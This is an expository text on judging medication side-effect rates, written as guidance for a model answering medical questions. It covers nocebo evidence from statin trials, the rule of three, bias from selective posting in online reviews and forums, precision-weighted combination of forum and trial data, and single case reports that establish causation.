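People who stop taking statins usually blame side effects. *Statin intolerance and statin-associated muscular pain*, a German review, reports muscle symptoms in up to a third of patients in registries and everyday practice, while large trials find far lower rates that match those on placebo. The SAMSON trial tested this on people who were sure that statins had harmed them, and Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) describe it in full in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*.

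The investigators recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four held atorvastatin, four held identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Every day the participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone app, and they could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill. Forty-nine completed the year.

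| Month | Average symptom score | Months that participants cut short |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | Not applicable |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 38 of 221 (17%) |
| Statin | 16.3 | 46 of 213 (22%) |

Symptoms rose by 8.3 points on the statin and 7.4 points on placebo, so about 90% of the increase also occurred without the drug. This is a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm from a treatment produces real symptoms. The participants did feel worse on statins, as they had said, but mostly not because of the drug itself.

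These results also affect how much a model should infer when a patient stops a drug, feels better, restarts it and feels worse. The drug X example assumed that this pattern was six times as probable if the drug was the cause. In SAMSON, symptoms came on as strongly with placebo as with the statin, and eased as much when people stopped. If drug X's insomnia behaved the same way, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the probability would stay near 40% instead of rising to 80%. Stopping and restarting is more informative when the patient doesn't know whether a tablet is the drug or a placebo, or when expectation is unlikely to cause the reaction, as with a rash.

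The 90% figure warrants some caution. The investigators had planned to calculate a ratio for each person and average the ratios, but some people felt no worse on statins than on nothing, which made their ratios meaningless. The planned analysis gave 2.2, with an interval from −62.3 to 66.7. On an independent statistician's advice, they pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio. Howard and colleagues report both results, and the average scores show the same pattern without any ratio. The trial tested one statin at one dose, 20 mg, on people whose symptoms had started quickly, so it provides little evidence about harms that develop more slowly.

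Other evidence mostly agrees. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial, in which muscle symptom scores averaged 1.68 out of 10 on a statin and 1.85 on placebo. According to *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, that trial randomised 200 patients. But the German review also cites a trial of atorvastatin at 80 mg, four times SAMSON's dose, in which 9.4% of people on the statin had muscle pain, compared with 4.6% on placebo.

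SAMSON's months without tablets also help to interpret drug X's 3%. Some people in the placebo group may have slept badly because they expected to. The 2-point difference is therefore the effect of the drug's chemistry alone, and someone who starts taking the drug could also lose sleep through worry. A user who wants to know whether they will sleep worse may care about both effects.

### What trials miss

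In 2026, Reith and colleagues checked 66 side effects listed on statin labels, other than muscle problems and diabetes, against trial records. Only four were clearly more common in people taking statins, and sleep disturbance was not among them. So a model shouldn't treat a label's list of possible side effects as a list of established ones. But even with 154,664 participants and a typical follow-up of almost five years, the trials could have missed harms that are rare or take longer to appear.

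Trial participants also differ from the people who later take the drug. Only 28% of those in the placebo-controlled statin trials were women. Some trials give everybody the drug for a few weeks before randomising them, and people who feel ill in those weeks may drop out before side effects are counted.

Investigators can also fail to record milder symptoms. According to a table from Reith and colleagues, investigators in six of the 23 statin trials mainly collected serious events, either alone or with a chosen list of others. This need not bias the comparison between groups, since investigators looked for the same things in both, but it makes the rates too low. If investigators in the drug X trial recorded only half of all insomnia in each group, the true rates would be 10% and 6%. The rate ratio would still be 5/3 and the drug's share of cases would still be 40%, but the excess due to the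 drug would be 4 points instead of 2. A trial in which investigators asked every participant about sleep each week gives a better base rate than one in which they waited for participants to complain.

### When nobody has had the side effect

Suppose none of the 400 people on drug X had a seizure. The rate in the trial is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the risk is p, the probability that none of n people has a seizure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the "rule of three". For 400 people, this is 0.75%, so the trial is compatible with a seizure risk of up to about 1 in 133.

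*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. By the same rule, investigators need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm. The drug X trial would miss such a harm 96% of the time.

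The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any case that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) advises readers who read "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long.

The rule of three matters for personal reports because many rare side effects are first discovered after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) notes that when companies put a frequency for such a side effect on the label, regulators advise them to apply the rule of three to their trials instead of using the rate of spontaneous reports. The result is an upper limit, which can make the side effect look more common than it is. A model should therefore write "fewer than about 1 in 133", not "1 in 133".

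Other knowledge can lower the upper limit on a risk. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new dye for X-ray scans that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the older dye caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and it would be odd to ignore that. They gave the older dye's record the weight of 28 imaginary patients with a total of 0.042 reactions. Adding the 167 real patients gives 0.042 reactions in 195 patients, or about 0.02%, with an upper limit of 0.11%.

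They also warn against treating the ceiling as the safe choice. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives, and she did have the disorder. Using the rule of three's ceiling as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having it at 1.8%, about a third of the 5.3% given by their best estimate of that rate.

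### Critics of the hierarchy

John Worrall is one of three philosophers who have made influential criticisms of the evidence hierarchy. In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), he attacked the idea that randomising makes two groups alike. Countless things affect how people sleep, so in any one trial some of them will probably be unevenly spread between the groups. Most of the poor sleepers might, by chance, have ended up taking drug X. Worrall thought a careful study that matched patients on the factors known to matter could be just as good as a randomised trial.

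In 2013 the statistician Stephen Senn answered the objection to randomising by arguing that a valid trial doesn't need perfectly matched groups, because the interval around its result already allows for chance differences between them. Drug X's interval, which runs from slightly fewer cases to 5 points more, already allows for the chance that the drug group had more poor sleepers to begin with. No similar calculation can allow for how people who choose a drug differ from those who don't. Worrall's case for good studies without randomisation has held up better. Jeremy Howick, who defended much of evidence-based medicine in a 2011 book, accepted such studies when the effect is larger than all the plausible biases together could produce. GRADE's rules for raising a rating rest on the same reasoning.

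Nancy Cartwright argued in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) that a good trial shows that a treatment worked for the people in it, but whether it will work elsewhere depends on facts that the trial did not test. In a later book, she and Jeremy Hardie used the example of class sizes. A randomised trial in Tennessee found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the state, had to hire many inexperienced teachers and find extra rooms, and saw little clear benefit.

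Defenders can point out that GRADE reviewers lower their rating when a trial fits the question poorly, and that a stranger's forum post fits even less well. Cartwright could fairly answthat readers still can't tell from a lower rating what will happen in the new setting. Her argument probably matters less for side effects than for benefits. Guyatt and colleagues expect a drug's harms to be similar whichever illness it treats, and they let reviewers apply evidence of harm from one condition to another with little or no reduction in certainty.

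In *Medical Nihilism* (2018) and earlier papers, Jacob Stegenga objected that ranking studies by type ignores most of what makes evidence good or bad. GRADE adds steps to address this, but they depend on judgement. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that assessors often disagree when they use a leading checklist for bias in trials. They also describe one review that counted a study as high-risk after a single serious fault and another that required three. A GRADE rating is therefore best read as an informed opinion with stated reasons.

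Stegenga also argued that medical research systematically underestimates harms, because companies design trials mainly to detect benefits. This criticism matters most for a model answering questions about side effects, and the statin trials that recorded only serious or selected events partly support it. Pooling many trials makes rare harms easier to find but cannot recover symptoms that nobody wrote down. A model therefore has reason to treat a trial's count of mild side effects as a likely underestimate, but not to accept the forum's 30%, which has errors of its own.

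### When no base rate exists

Often there is no trial or count. Guyatt and colleagues advise using evidence from the nearest available group, saying so, and lowering the certainty to reflect the poor match. They consider even very weak evidence better than none. For example, a guideline on pancreatitis in children relied on studies of adults because there was very little research on antibiotics at that age, and it described the evidence as limited. Many experts use indirect evidence like this without admitting it, and one study found that most recommendations labelled "expert opinion" rested on it.

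Suppose a user asks about drug Y, a new relative of drug X, and nobody has tested drug Y's effects on sleep. Drug X's 5% is a sensible starting point, but using the full 20 cases in 400 people would make the estimate too precise for a different drug. Following Winkler and colleagues' approach, a model could keep the 5% but give it the weight of only 40 people, or 2 cases in 40. The 95% range then widens to between 0.6% and 13%. The number 40 is a judgement, and it should be lower the less alike the drugs are.

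A low weight also lets new evidence change the estimate quickly. If a small study then finds insomnia in 6 of 60 people on drug Y, the estimate becomes 8 in 100, or 8%. If the model had given drug X's record its full weight of 400, the estimate would be only 5.7%.

The nearest group can still mislead if it differs in an important way. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19. When the omicron variant arrived, the patients were much the same but the virus had changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies were much less effective against it. A World Health Organization panel recommended against them without waiting for new trials. For drug Y, a model should check whether anything known about the drug, such as how long it stays in the body, makes drug X a poor guide to its effect on sleep. If it finds nothing, it could write: "I found no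 trial that measured insomnia on drug Y. About 5% of people on drug X, a similar medicine, had insomnia, so the rate for drug Y could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%."

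## Correcting for who posts and combining the reports with the base rate

In the trial, 5% of people taking drug X had insomnia, but 30% of the forum's posters report it. Before a model can combine these figures, it has to work out what the posters' reports imply about everyone who takes the drug.

Suppose 10,000 people take drug X and 1,250 of them, or 12.5%, have insomnia. If 4.8% of the people with insomnia and 1.6% of the other 8,750 post on the forum, it will have 60 posters with insomnia and 140 without. The rate of insomnia among posters is then 30% instead of 12.5%, because people with insomnia were three times as likely to post, a multiple called the posting ratio, R.

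In general, let p be the true rate, a the probability that someone with insomnia posts, and b the probability that someone without it posts. Out of N people on the drug, N × p × a have insomnia and post, and N × (1 − p) × b sleep well and post. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of insomnia among posters:

observed odds = p / (1 − p) × a / b = true odds × R

A model corrects the forum's figure by dividing the observed odds, 60 to 140, by R. The table shows what those odds imply for different values of R if 10,000 people take the drug.

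| R | Share of people with insomnia who post | Share of others who post | True rate of insomnia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 11.8% | 1.5% | 5.1% |

Every row produces the same 60 posters out of 200, so a model can't determine from the count alone which row is right. More posts wouldn't help, since 6,000 cases among 20,000 posters would fit all four rows equally well. If R is about 8, the forum reports are consistent with the trial.

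The formula is Bayes's rule again, with R as the likelihood ratio, because posting is evidence about how someone slept. As in the taxicab problem, the correction applies to odds, not percentages, so a model that divided 30% by 3 would get 10% instead of the correct 12.5%.

Real posts also don't fit the formula exactly. Some of the 140 may have slept badly but written about the price of the tablets instead. A model that counts posts would class them as sleeping well, which makes insomnia look rarer and partly offsets the effect of a high R.

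### Amazon reviews compared with trials

The best evidence on how much selective posting can distort the impression of a medical outcome comes from reviews that contain numbers. *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments* (de Barra, 2017) compares 1,675 Amazon reviews of three products with clinical trial results. Benecol chews (526 reviews) and CholestOff (382) lower cholesterol, and orlistat (767), sold as Alli, helps people lose weight by blocking fat absorption. De Barra chose products with more than 300 reviews, good trials and an outcome that people report in numbers. The last requirement ruled out painkillers.

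De Barra took the change in cholesterol or weight and the length of treatment from each review. One reviewer wrote that his cholesterol had dropped 30 points within a few months and had gone from 245 to 196 after two years. De Barra recorded this as a fall of 49 over two years, because he used the longer period whenever a review gave two. He ignored any results a reviewer reported for a spouse. Only 161 of the cholesterol reviews gave a usable change in total cholesterol, and 250 of the orlistat reviews gave a usable change in weight.

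De Barra compared the reviews with the before-and-after change among the people who took the product in each trial. Comparing them with the difference between drug and placebo would have been unfair to the reviewers, who know only their readings before and after. People tend to start treatment when a reading is unusually high, so the next one is often lower anyway, and some change their diet at the same time. Their reviews would therefore show a bigger fall than the drug's own effect even if every customer posted. The before-and-after change in the trials includes the same extra improvement.

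| Product and outcome | Average change in trials | Average change in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Benecol, total cholesterol | −14 mg/dl | −45 mg/dl |
| CholestOff, total cholesterol | −13 mg/dl | −30 mg/dl |
| Orlistat, weight after about three months | −2 to −3 kg | −10 kg |

The orlistat figures come from the Science News article *Online reviews can make over-the-counter drugs look way too effective*. None of the nine Benecol trials found an average fall of more than 24 mg/dl, so the reviewers' average was far outside the trials' range. De Barra also compared this distortion with each product's benefit over a placebo or other control. The distortion was about three times as large as the benefit for CholestOff, four times for orlistat and six times for Benecol.

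The two cholesterol products did about equally well in trials, but Benecol looked much better in reviews. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.04), but it suggests that R can vary even between similar products sold on the same site. If so, a shopper can't assume that the better-reviewed product is the better one, even after allowing for all reviews being too positive.

*How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) analyzed 1,901 Amazon reviews of diet books and fertility pills. People who reviewed the Atkins diet after about six months reported losing 25 kg on average, while people in trials lost about 7 kg. Of the 69 reviewers at that stage, 64 (93%) reported losing at least 10 kg, compared with 19 of 71 people (27%) in a trial whose investigators shared their data.

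From these counts, the odds of having lost 10 kg were 64 to 5 among reviewers and 19 to 52 in the trial, so the posting ratio R was about 35. Only five reviewers had lost less, so any value from about 12 to 100 is plausible. For the fertility pills, R was about 1.8. In the first month of use, 100 of 190 reviewers said they had become pregnant, compared with 129 of 340 women in a German study who were trying to conceive without the pills. The true ratio was probably higher, because many reviewers had already been trying for a year or more, while the German study excluded couples with known fertility problems.

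### Other explanations for the gap

A company could have written the glowing reviews itself. De Barra and colleagues reasoned that fake reviews would cluster around certain dates, such as the launch of a new edition. They divided the Atkins reviews into ten periods between 1996 and 2012 and found a gap of similar size in each. This makes a burst of fakes unlikely, although the check would miss fakes posted at a steady rate. For the 2017 study, de Barra also used a commercial fake-review detector, which rated 90% to 100% of the reviews as reliable. Both sets of reviews predate the language models that now make fakes easy to produce.

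Some reviewers probably exaggerated, but it is hard to believe that people who had lost 7 kg routinely claimed 25, and the reviewers of fertility pills had little reason to invent a pregnancy. People with poor results may also have posted without giving numbers. Diet reviews with numbers did have slightly higher ratings, at 4.4 stars compared with 4.1 for all reviews, but the gap in outcomes remained when the researchers selected reviews with numbers so that their star ratings matched those of the whole set.

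Disappointed people may also have given up, which is harder to rule out. Someone who reviews a diet after six months has usually stuck to it that long, while the trial also weighed people who had stopped. In his 2017 study of drugs, De Barra thought it likely that people continue longer with treatments that seem to work. If so, only part of the gap between the reviews and the trial comes from disappointed people not posting, and the rest comes from people quitting. The correction is the same either way if a model is estimating the average result for everyone who starts a treatment. If a user asks what happens to people who keep going, the reviews may be less misleading than R = 35 implies.

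People who buy a product online also differ from people who join a trial. De Barra expected most of these differences to make the trials look better, because trials recruit the patients most likely to benefit and journals prefer to publish successes. People in the Atkins trial also met a dietitian in small groups every week for eight weeks.

The distortion can also reverse the ranking of two treatments. Suppose people who do badly never post and everyone else does. Out of 100 people, treatment A helps 60, leaves 20 unchanged and fails the other 20 badly. Treatment B also helps 60 but fails 40 badly. Treatment A is better, yet only 75% of the people who post about it report improvement, compared with 100% for treatment B, because the 20 people it leaves unchanged still post. De Barra and colleagues proved more generally that for almost any treatment, there is a worse one that would look better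 under some pattern of posting in which people with better results are more likely to post.

### Why ratings form a J

In the trials above, the missing people were those with poor results. Product ratings usually lack people with middling experiences too. A chart of ratings on a site such as Amazon tends to be J-shaped, with some one-star ratings, few in the middle and many five-star ratings. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that extreme ratings dominated on most of them, though to very different degrees.

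Experiments suggest that people's opinions of most products are less extreme than online ratings imply. When everyone in one group had to rate the same music CD, only 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, while the CD's Amazon ratings formed a J-shaped distribution. Schoenmueller and colleagues asked some students to review the last restaurant they had visited and others to review the one they were most likely to write about. The first group mostly gave four stars, and the second gave extreme ratings much more often. The same pattern appeared on Yelp, where infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57% of the time, compared with 36% for frequent reviewers of the same restaurants. Someone who reviews nearly every meal is less able to select only the best and worst.

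Two kinds of selection produce the J-shaped distribution of ratings. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which raises the share of top ratings. Buyers with strong feelings are then more likely to write reviews. Only the second kind matters much to a user who already plans to buy the product, since that user belongs to the group that chose it. A user who is still unsure has to allow for both.

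The second kind of selection can occur even if unhappy people are no more eager to write. In *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) proposed that people with middling experiences forget, or find something better to do, before they post. In their model, a person posts with probability r in each period and, if they don't post, drops out for good with probability φ. The probability that they ever post is then r / [1 − (1 − r)(1 − φ)].

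Suppose everyone on drug X has a 2% chance of posting about it in any week while they are still interested. Each week, 2% of the people who lie awake every night lose interest, compared with 20% of the people who sleep well. About 51% of the first group and 9% of the second will eventually post, so R is 5.5 even though interested people in both groups are equally likely to post in any given week.

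Brandes and colleagues tested their model on a European travel site that sent customers reminder emails one, two, five or nine days after their trips, with the delay chosen at random. Customers who had received a reminder wrote 10% fewer extreme reviews than customers who had not yet received one. If people with strong feelings were simply more eager to post, reminders should have raised the share of extreme reviews. The result supports the idea that forgetting plays a part, though most of the extremity remained even with reminders.

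*Why online reviews are mainly positive*, from Columbia Business School, reports the researchers' advice that shoppers pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the ratings. That may help people find a popular song or restaurant, but it doesn't help with side effects, because a widely used drug will attract many complaints even if only a small share of its users have side effects.

### Praise, complaint and people who leave

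Measuring R directly requires data on the experiences of people who never post. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses such data from a hotel group, whose guests rated their stays in a private survey whether or not they later wrote a public review. Very dissatisfied guests, who gave 4 out of 10 or less, made up 5% of those surveyed but 10% of those who wrote a review without being asked. The odds were therefore 5:95 in the survey and 10:90 in the unprompted reviews, which makes R about 2.1 for a very bad stay.

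Yet the public ratings were too favourable on average. Karaman estimated that a typical hotel's guests would give it 4.41 stars in private, while its unprompted reviews would average about 4.5. Delighted guests were also more likely to write than guests with middling stays, and they far outnumbered angry guests. So the same reviews exaggerated both how often stays went badly and how good the average stay was. A model that describes a set of reviews as "too positive" or "too negative" therefore needs to specify whether it is referring to the average rating or the share of bad stays.

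Selection favoured the dieter who lost 25 kg on Amazon, and it probably favours the person who can't sleep on a thread about side effects. Science News reports that de Barra suspects stories about harm may spread especially well when they are frightening. This gives some reason to expect an R above 1 for insomnia on drug X, though none of these studies measured it.

The figure is also subject to survivorship bias, because it depends on who is still on the forum when a model reads it. In *Exploring Online Peer Support Groups for Adults Experiencing Long COVID*, a British interview study, interviewees said that members who recovered often left, so stories of recovery were uncommon. One member was alarmed to find people who had been ill for 18 months.

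Even if everyone who falls ill joins a forum, it can overrepresent long illness because people who stay ill remain members for longer. Suppose 100 people join a group each month. Ninety recover and leave after one month, and ten stay ill and remain for a year. At any time, the group contains about 90 people who will soon recover and 120 who are ill for the long term. Long illness affects 10% of those who join but 57% of those present. Counting everyone who joined in a given month, including those who have since left, would avoid this error.

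Some people with mild illness never join. One woman in *Challenges of Inclusion*, another interview study of long covid, felt the groups were for people "more poorly than I am". But people also leave for reasons unrelated to recovery. *Strategic Withdrawal as Empowerment for Individuals With Depression in Internet Support Groups* describes a group's founder who left after members stopped posting, because the founder still needed to discuss treatment with others who had the same condition.

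A forum for people who take a drug can also make a side effect look rarer than it is, because people who have the side effect may leave. Those whom drug X keeps awake may stop taking it and lose interest in the forum, while satisfied users stay for years. If this happens often enough, R falls below 1 and the true rate is higher than 30%. A thread for newcomers and a thread for long-term users could therefore give opposite impressions of the same drug. A model should check how long the posters have been taking the drug and whether anyone who stopped is still posting.

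### Estimating the posting ratio

When a trial has measured several side effects, a model can use the ones it isn't being asked about to gauge how forum reports differ from trial results. For each one, it calculates the odds in the trial and on the forum, then divides one by the other. Suppose the drug X trial and forum gave these counts.

| Side effect | Trial, taking drug X | Forum | R |
|---|---|---|---|
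| Dry mouth | 60 of 400 | 46 of 200 | 1.7 |
| Headache | 40 of 400 | 50 of 200 | 3.0 |
| Vivid dreams | 8 of 400 | 20 of 200 | 5.4 |

For headache, the forum's odds are 50 to 150 and the trial's are 40 to 360, so the ratio is 3. The three ratios centre on about 3, and their spread suggests that the ratio for another side effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 9. Three ratios are too few to establish that range, so it is partly a judgement. Insomnia's own ratio, about 8, can't be used to correct the forum's insomnia figure, because the result would just be the trial's 5%, with nothing added by the forum.

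*Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) tested a correction based on past data in a case where the truth was known. Researchers often discuss their conference review scores online, and the scores they report are higher than those of submissions overall. The study used complete records from the conference's previous round to estimate the scores of all submissions. The corrected estimate was consistently closer to the truth than the raw one, though it removed only part of the bias. The method relied on complete past records, which few drugs have.

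Yardsticks fail when people post about one side effect much more readily than another. According to a 2015 review summarised in *The Role of Social Media for Identifying Adverse Drug Events Data*, social media contained more reports of side effects than other sources, especially of those that were mild or that patients could feel. Many studies listed in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* also found that the events on social media were less serious. A ratio based on headaches may therefore suit insomnia reasonably well but be useless for liver damage, which shows up in a blood test.

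The mix also changes with where people report. *Comparative analysis of semaglutide induced adverse reactions* found that stomach and bowel problems made up 64% of the side effects in online patient reviews of the diabetes and weight-loss drug, but 28% of those in the FDA's database. Neither figure is the true share. A model should check that a posting ratio worked out for one site holds for another before using it there.

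Another approach is to ask a random sample of people about their experiences. Karaman's hotel group invited a random quarter of the guests who had completed its survey to write a public review. The resulting ratings matched the private ones much more closely, mainly because guests with middling stays were more likely to write when asked. A pharmacy could similarly message a random sample of people four weeks after they first collected drug X.

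An invitation doesn't remove the bias, because people still choose whether to accept. Guests who had given 10 out of 10 made up 35% of those invited but 43% of those who wrote a review, so R was still 1.4 for a perfect score. The average solicited rating was as inflated as the unsolicited one. Karaman's private ratings are also limited, because only about 2% of guests answered the survey and the analysis covered only members of the hotel's loyalty scheme. If unhappy guests ignored the survey too, the private ratings wouldn't show that they were missing. The pharmacy would face the same problem, and it would miss people who stopped the drug early if it contacted only those who returned for a refill.

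A researcher could instead survey people who read the forum but don't post, often called lurkers. But people who don't post tend not to answer surveys either. In *Self-Reported Differences in Empowerment Between Lurkers and Posters*, a study of online patient groups, lurkers made up only 21% of respondents, although earlier research had put their average share of health groups at 45.5%. They were also more likely to abandon the questionnaire. Such a survey still leaves out everyone who takes the drug but has never looked at the forum, probably the largest group for most medicines.

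A survey that reached a fair sample of everyone taking drug X would supply the base rate directly, without the forum. The survey's posting ratio would still be useful for interpreting the same forum later, for example to estimate the frequency of a side effect that the survey left out.

### How many patients 200 posts are worth

Suppose a model estimates that R is about 3 for insomnia, with a 95% range from 1 to 9. The range runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, as in a log-normal distribution, where the logarithm of R follows a bell curve. The corrected rate is then 12.5%, with a range from about 4% to 31%. Much of that uncertainty would remain however many posts the model read.

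One way to express this loss is the effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people who would carry as much information as the reports at hand. The older version of this idea allows for the loss of precision when some answers count more than others, but it ignores selection bias. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a version in 2018 that includes it. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out, the error in a sample's average is exactly

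error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here n is the sample size, N is the population size, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between having the outcome and being in the sample. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. Self-selection can make it larger, and even a small ρ can cause a large error in the estimate when the population is big.

*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) reports that survey answers about voting for Donald Trump from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible American voters, were no more accurate than truthful answers from a random sample of about 400 would have been. The formula implies a correlation of only about 0.005. Meng's summary of the problem, quoted in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), is "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US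 Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found the same problem in very large surveys about covid vaccination, where people put too much confidence in the results because of the surveys' size.

If the true rate of insomnia on drug X is 5%, the forum's raw 30% is off by 25 percentage points. Suppose we instead asked one randomly chosen patient and estimated the rate as 100% if they had insomnia and 0% if they didn't. The root-mean-square error would be about 22 points, so without a correction, the 200 posts would give a less accurate estimate than that one patient.

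The correction for R makes them worth more. The increase is easier to calculate in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because dividing by R then becomes subtraction and the uncertainties, measured as variances (squared standard deviations), add up.

- The log odds among posters are ln(60/140) = −0.85. Subtracting ln 3 = 1.10 gives −1.95, which is a rate of 12.5%.
- Chance variation in the 200 posts contributes a variance of 1/60 + 1/140 = 0.024.
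- The range for R runs from ln 1 = 0 to ln 9 = 2.20. Half of that is 1.10, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 0.56 and a variance of 0.314.
- The total variance is 0.338, and 93% of it comes from not knowing R.

A random sample of n patients with a true rate of 12.5% would have a variance of 1 / (n × 0.125 × 0.875). Setting this equal to 0.338 gives n = 27, so the forum's 200 posters give a model about as much information as 27 randomly chosen patients would. With unlimited posters, the 0.024 would vanish and the 0.314 would remain, which gives n = 29, the equivalent of only two more patients.

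Better knowledge of R helps far more. If further yardsticks narrowed its range to between 2 and 4.5, the same 200 posts would be as informative as data from about 138 patients. A model with time available should therefore learn how people come to post before it reads more posts.

### Adding the trial

Once the forum and trial estimates are on the same scale, a model can combine them by giving each a weight of 1 divided by its variance. Statisticians call this precision weighting, and it gives more influence to the less uncertain source.

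| Step | Forum | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| People with insomnia | 60 of 200 | 20 of 400 |
| Log odds before correction | −0.85 | −2.94 |
| Log odds after correction | −1.95 | −2.94 |
| Variance from chance | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| Variance from uncertainty about R | 0.314 | None |
| Total variance | 0.338 | 0.053 |
| Weight | 2.96 | 19.0 |

The combined log odds are (2.96 × −1.95 + 19.0 × −2.94) / (2.96 + 19.0) = −2.81. This corresponds to odds of 0.060 and a rate of 5.7%, with a 95% range from 3.8% to 8.4%. The forum gets about 13% of the weight and raises the estimate by 0.7 percentage points.

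Naive pooling adds up the raw counts as if all 600 people came from one survey. It gives 80 of 600, or 13.3%, which is more than twice the precision-weighted estimate. The pooled estimate would also get worse as the forum grew. With 20,000 posts and the same share reporting insomnia, pooling would give 29.5%, while precision weighting would still give 5.7%.

A rough version of the calculation needs no logarithms. It treats the forum's reports as equivalent to data from 27 patients with a rate of 12.5%, or about 3.4 cases. Adding these to the trial's 20 cases in 400 people gives 23.4 in 427, or 5.5%.

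The best guess for R has little effect on the combined rate, which would be 6.0% if the guess were 2 instead of 3 and 5.3% if it were 5, with the same relative uncertainty. The uncertainty the model assigns to R matters more. If a model treated R as exactly 3, the forum would get most of the weight and the combined rate would rise to 9.5%. The two sources would also conflict, because the forum's range would be 9.5% to 16% and the trial's 3.3% to 7.6%. An average of two figures that can't both be right is rarely a good estimate, so a model that finds such a conflict should look for a mistake in one of them. With the wider range for R, the forum's range is 4% to 31%, which covers most of the trial's.

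All of this assumes that the trial and the forum cover the same kind of people and define insomnia the same way. It also treats chance as the trial's only source of error, although investigators may have missed milder cases. A model can allow for such errors in the same way as for R. If the trial's odds could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the trial's variance would rise from 0.053 to 0.178, and the forum's share of the weight from 13% to 34%. The combined estimate would then be 6.9%, with a range from 3.7% to 12.7%. If the model had reason to think that investigators were more likely to miss cases than to invent them, it should raise the estimate further.

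## When reports should outweigh the base rate

In the combined estimate for drug X, the trial got 87% of the weight and the forum 13%. That split suits a question about how common insomnia is. Questions about cause are different, because one well-documented case can show that a drug did harm even if that harm appeared in no trial.

### Single cases that prove a cause

Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, described four kinds of side effect for which a single good case report is enough to blame the drug:

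- **The drug forms part of the injury.** Triamterene, a diuretic, can crystallise in the urine. If a laboratory finds that a patient's stone consists almost entirely of triamterene, the drug made the stone.
- **The injury is exactly where the drug was.** Aspirin held against the gum can cause an ulcer at that spot, and some cancer drugs damage the tissue around a vein if they leak during an injection.
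- **A test reproduces the injury.** To check whether a drug makes someone's skin react to sunlight, doctors apply it to small patches of skin and shine ultraviolet light on some of them. They compare these with patches that had the light or the drug alone.
- **The product infected the patient.** BCG, a live bacterium that doctors put into the bladder to treat cancer, occasionally spreads to other organs, where a laboratory can identify the same strain.

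Aronson and Hauben treat the first kind as strong evidence that the drug caused the harm, but warn that the drug may be present without having caused it. For example, a stone that contains only a little triamterene may have been there before the patient took the drug.

Bayes's rule explains why the base rate matters so little in these cases. Suppose a drug causes 1 in 10,000 of the kidney stones in people who take it, and a laboratory would mistake an ordinary stone for one made of the drug once in a million tests. The prior odds that the drug made a given stone are 1 to 9,999, and a positive test has a likelihood ratio of about a million, so the posterior odds are about 100 to 1. A trial of 400 people that found no such stones wouldn't contradict this, because a trial that small would usually miss such a rare harm.

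The stone still doesn't show how large the risk is to other people. Aronson and Hauben note that measuring that risk takes separate data, even when nobody doubts the cause.

Few forum posts include laboratory results, so a model usually has to judge a poster's explanation by the symptom she describes. The model has better reason to believe her when she blames a tablet for an ulcer that formed where the tablet sat than when she blames it for a bad night's sleep, because insomnia looks much the same whatever causes it.

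### Stopping and restarting the drug

Doctors more often judge cause by timing. They ask whether a symptom began after the first dose, faded when the patient stopped the drug and returned when the patient restarted it. Aronson and Hauben thought this could be strong evidence too, especially if the patient didn't know when the drug had been restarted. That condition matters because, in the SAMSON statin trial, symptoms came and went with placebo tablets almost as they did with statins.

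Suppose the woman who blames drug X for her insomnia agrees to a blind test. Over eight weeks, a pharmacist gives her the drug in four weeks and an identical placebo in the other four, in random order. She then uses how she slept to identify the drug weeks. There are 70 ways to choose four weeks out of eight, so a random guess would be right one time in 70. If we assume she would always succeed when the drug is the cause, getting all four right gives a likelihood ratio of 70. The prior odds of 8 to 12 become 560 to 12, and the probability that drug X disturbs her sleep rises from 40% to 98%.

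This assumes that she could not tell which tablets were real from other signs, such as a dry mouth. If she couldn't, her own result should count for far more than the trial when she decides whether to keep taking the drug. It should hardly change anyone else's estimate of how common insomnia is.

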